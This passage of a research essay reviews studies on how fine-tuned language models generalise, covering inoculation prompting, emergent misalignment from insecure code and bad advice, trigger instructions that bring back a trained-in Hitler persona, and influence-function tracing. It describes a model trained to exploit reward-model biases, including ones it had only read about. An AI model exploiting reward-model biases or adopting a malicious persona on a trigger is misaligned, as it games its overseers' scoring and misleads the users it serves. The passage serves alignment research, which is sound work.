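Inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour completely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format, and models trained this way called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten more models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% with it. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led models to call themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers.

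A model that responded to the meaning of an instruction shouldn't do something because it was told "never" to do it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same problem with an invented word, where negating the instruction often still triggered the bad behaviour. Surface similarity explains these cases, since the instructions share most of their words. It is a weaker explanation for another of Dubiński and colleagues' results, in which a model trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also misbehaved when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

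Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared the two kinds of similarity directly. They trained Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights on bad advice, using the same "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The smaller model then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no instruction and 48.1% with the original one. They tried many other instructions and measured how similar each was to the training, first by its text and then by the model's activations just before it answered. They did the same for models trained to write in capitals. The table shows how well each measure ranked the instructions by how strongly they brought the behaviour back, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation:

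| Behaviour and model | Similarity of text | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers, 7 billion weights | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Misaligned answers, 14 billion weights | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion weights | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion weights | −0.19 | 0.92 |

This is the best evidence so far for learned similarity, but it has weaknesses. Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where activations gave the best ranking, an advantage the text measure didn't have. For capital letters in the smaller model, that was layer 27 of 28, so close to the output that any two instructions leading to capitals may look similar there. The result for misaligned answers is more informative, because it comes from layer 16. Even there, activations could be similar because both instructions bring out the same malicious character. Kwon and colleagues note that their results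 are correlations. The natural next step would be to transplant the activations, as in the earlier tests.

The gradient explanation also predicts that training a model on its own answers should change it less than training it on another model's, because it should already assign higher probability to its own. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, again with an added instruction. After GPT-4.1 trained on another model's wrong answers, the original instruction made about 22% of its replies to unrelated questions misaligned. After it trained on its own wrong answers, the figure was about 12%, and related instructions no longer had any effect. Using the model's own wrong answers helped only one of the two other models they tested.

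### Biases the model had only read about

One experiment comes close to giving a model a goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on invented documents about biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during alignment training. One such bias was a tendency to give recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. Afterwards, it also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents.

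Surface similarity can't explain this. For a bias the model hasn't practised, the closest stored text is a document describing that bias, and copying it would produce an essay about reward models. The examples the model has practised show the right kind of behaviour, but for other biases.

Learned similarity can explain this only if two requests count as close when a reward model would score the same kind of answer highly for both. Such a measure would contain an aim, like the approval-seeking one described earlier. A character who flatters the judges or a model that aims for a high score would behave the same way. We can't tell from the experiment which account is right, but in all of them the model's behaviour follows its beliefs about what reward models score highly.

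This result contrasts with the earlier finding that language models often fail to combine two facts from separate documents. Here the model combined a description from one source with a habit from another, perhaps because its training included the same kind of combination for many other biases.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied training by reward for reasoning ability rather than alignment. They trained copies of one model on the same data, either by rewarding correct answers or by having it imitate worked solutions. On a science test outside the main training task, the original model scored 78.5, the imitating one 51.8 and the rewarded one 89.5. They looked for features that were more active in the rewarded model on questions that only it got right, and kept those that appeared in every task. Disabling these features reduced the rewarded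 model's performance, and strengthening them improved the original model's.

A small set of features that helps with many tasks looks more like a general change than a store of new examples. However, the analysis kept only features that appeared in every task, so it would have discarded any that worked for only one kind of problem. The finding shows that general features exist and matter, but not that they account for most of the improvement.

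### Tracing behaviour to training examples

A more direct approach is to ask which training examples caused a behaviour. To avoid retraining, researchers usually estimate this from gradients with *influence functions*. The influence of an example *z* is

$$I(z)=-\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

where *φ* measures the behaviour, *ℓ*(*z*) is the loss on the example, and *H* describes the curvature of the total loss. The formula compares two gradients, as the tangent kernel does, and corrects for how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in each direction.

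In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) first applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the most influential texts had a more abstract connection to the answer. But when the researchers reversed the order of the key phrases in a text, its influence fell almost to zero. These findings are evidence against a lookup that only counts shared words, since reversing two phrases leaves the words the same, and against one that compares facts regardless of wording.

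Such estimates may be unreliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on most tasks. They attributed this to the approximations that large models require and to the possibility that training had not converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's weights need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

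Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept Influence* that methods for tracing a single answer back to training data tend to return texts that share its wording, and that simple word matching can do as well or better at finding the source of a fact. This shared wording results from tracing a single answer, so it isn't evidence that the model works by surface lookup. Kowal and colleagues instead trace a direction in the activations that represents a concept such as "evil". Removing the examples they found this way and retraining the model had a stronger effect on emergent misalignment.

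Retraining is the best check on any such estimate. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied a model that gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They removed different fifths of the training data and retrained the model twelve times for each choice. The rate fell to about 40% without the fifth estimated to be most influential, and rose to almost 55% without the fifth estimated to be least influential. Removing a fifth at random made almost no difference, so the estimates do contain real information.

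That last result is a problem for the blended lookup. If the bad examples have a total similarity of 45 to the test questions and everything else has 55, removing a fifth of the bad ones at random leaves 36, so the rate should fall from 45% to 36/91, or about 40%. Training on a random 5% of the bad examples should reduce it to about 4%. Instead, Paulo and colleagues found that 5% was enough to produce slightly more misalignment than the full set. This is roughly what we would expect on the trait account, because a few hundred examples can determine what sort of character is speaking, and the rest add little.

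A lookup that copied only the few closest examples would be less sensitive to random removals, since other bad advice would replace the removed examples. It should also copy different examples for different questions, but influence scores calculated from one type of question, such as everyday advice, predicted reasonably well which examples caused misaligned answers to other types, such as questions about the model's worldview.

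However, when Paulo and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen and Llama models, they found that each model had its own set of most influential examples. Scores from one model helped to filter the data for another, but never as well as the second model's own scores. A similarity measure based on the text alone would give every model the same ranking, so it can't account for these differences.
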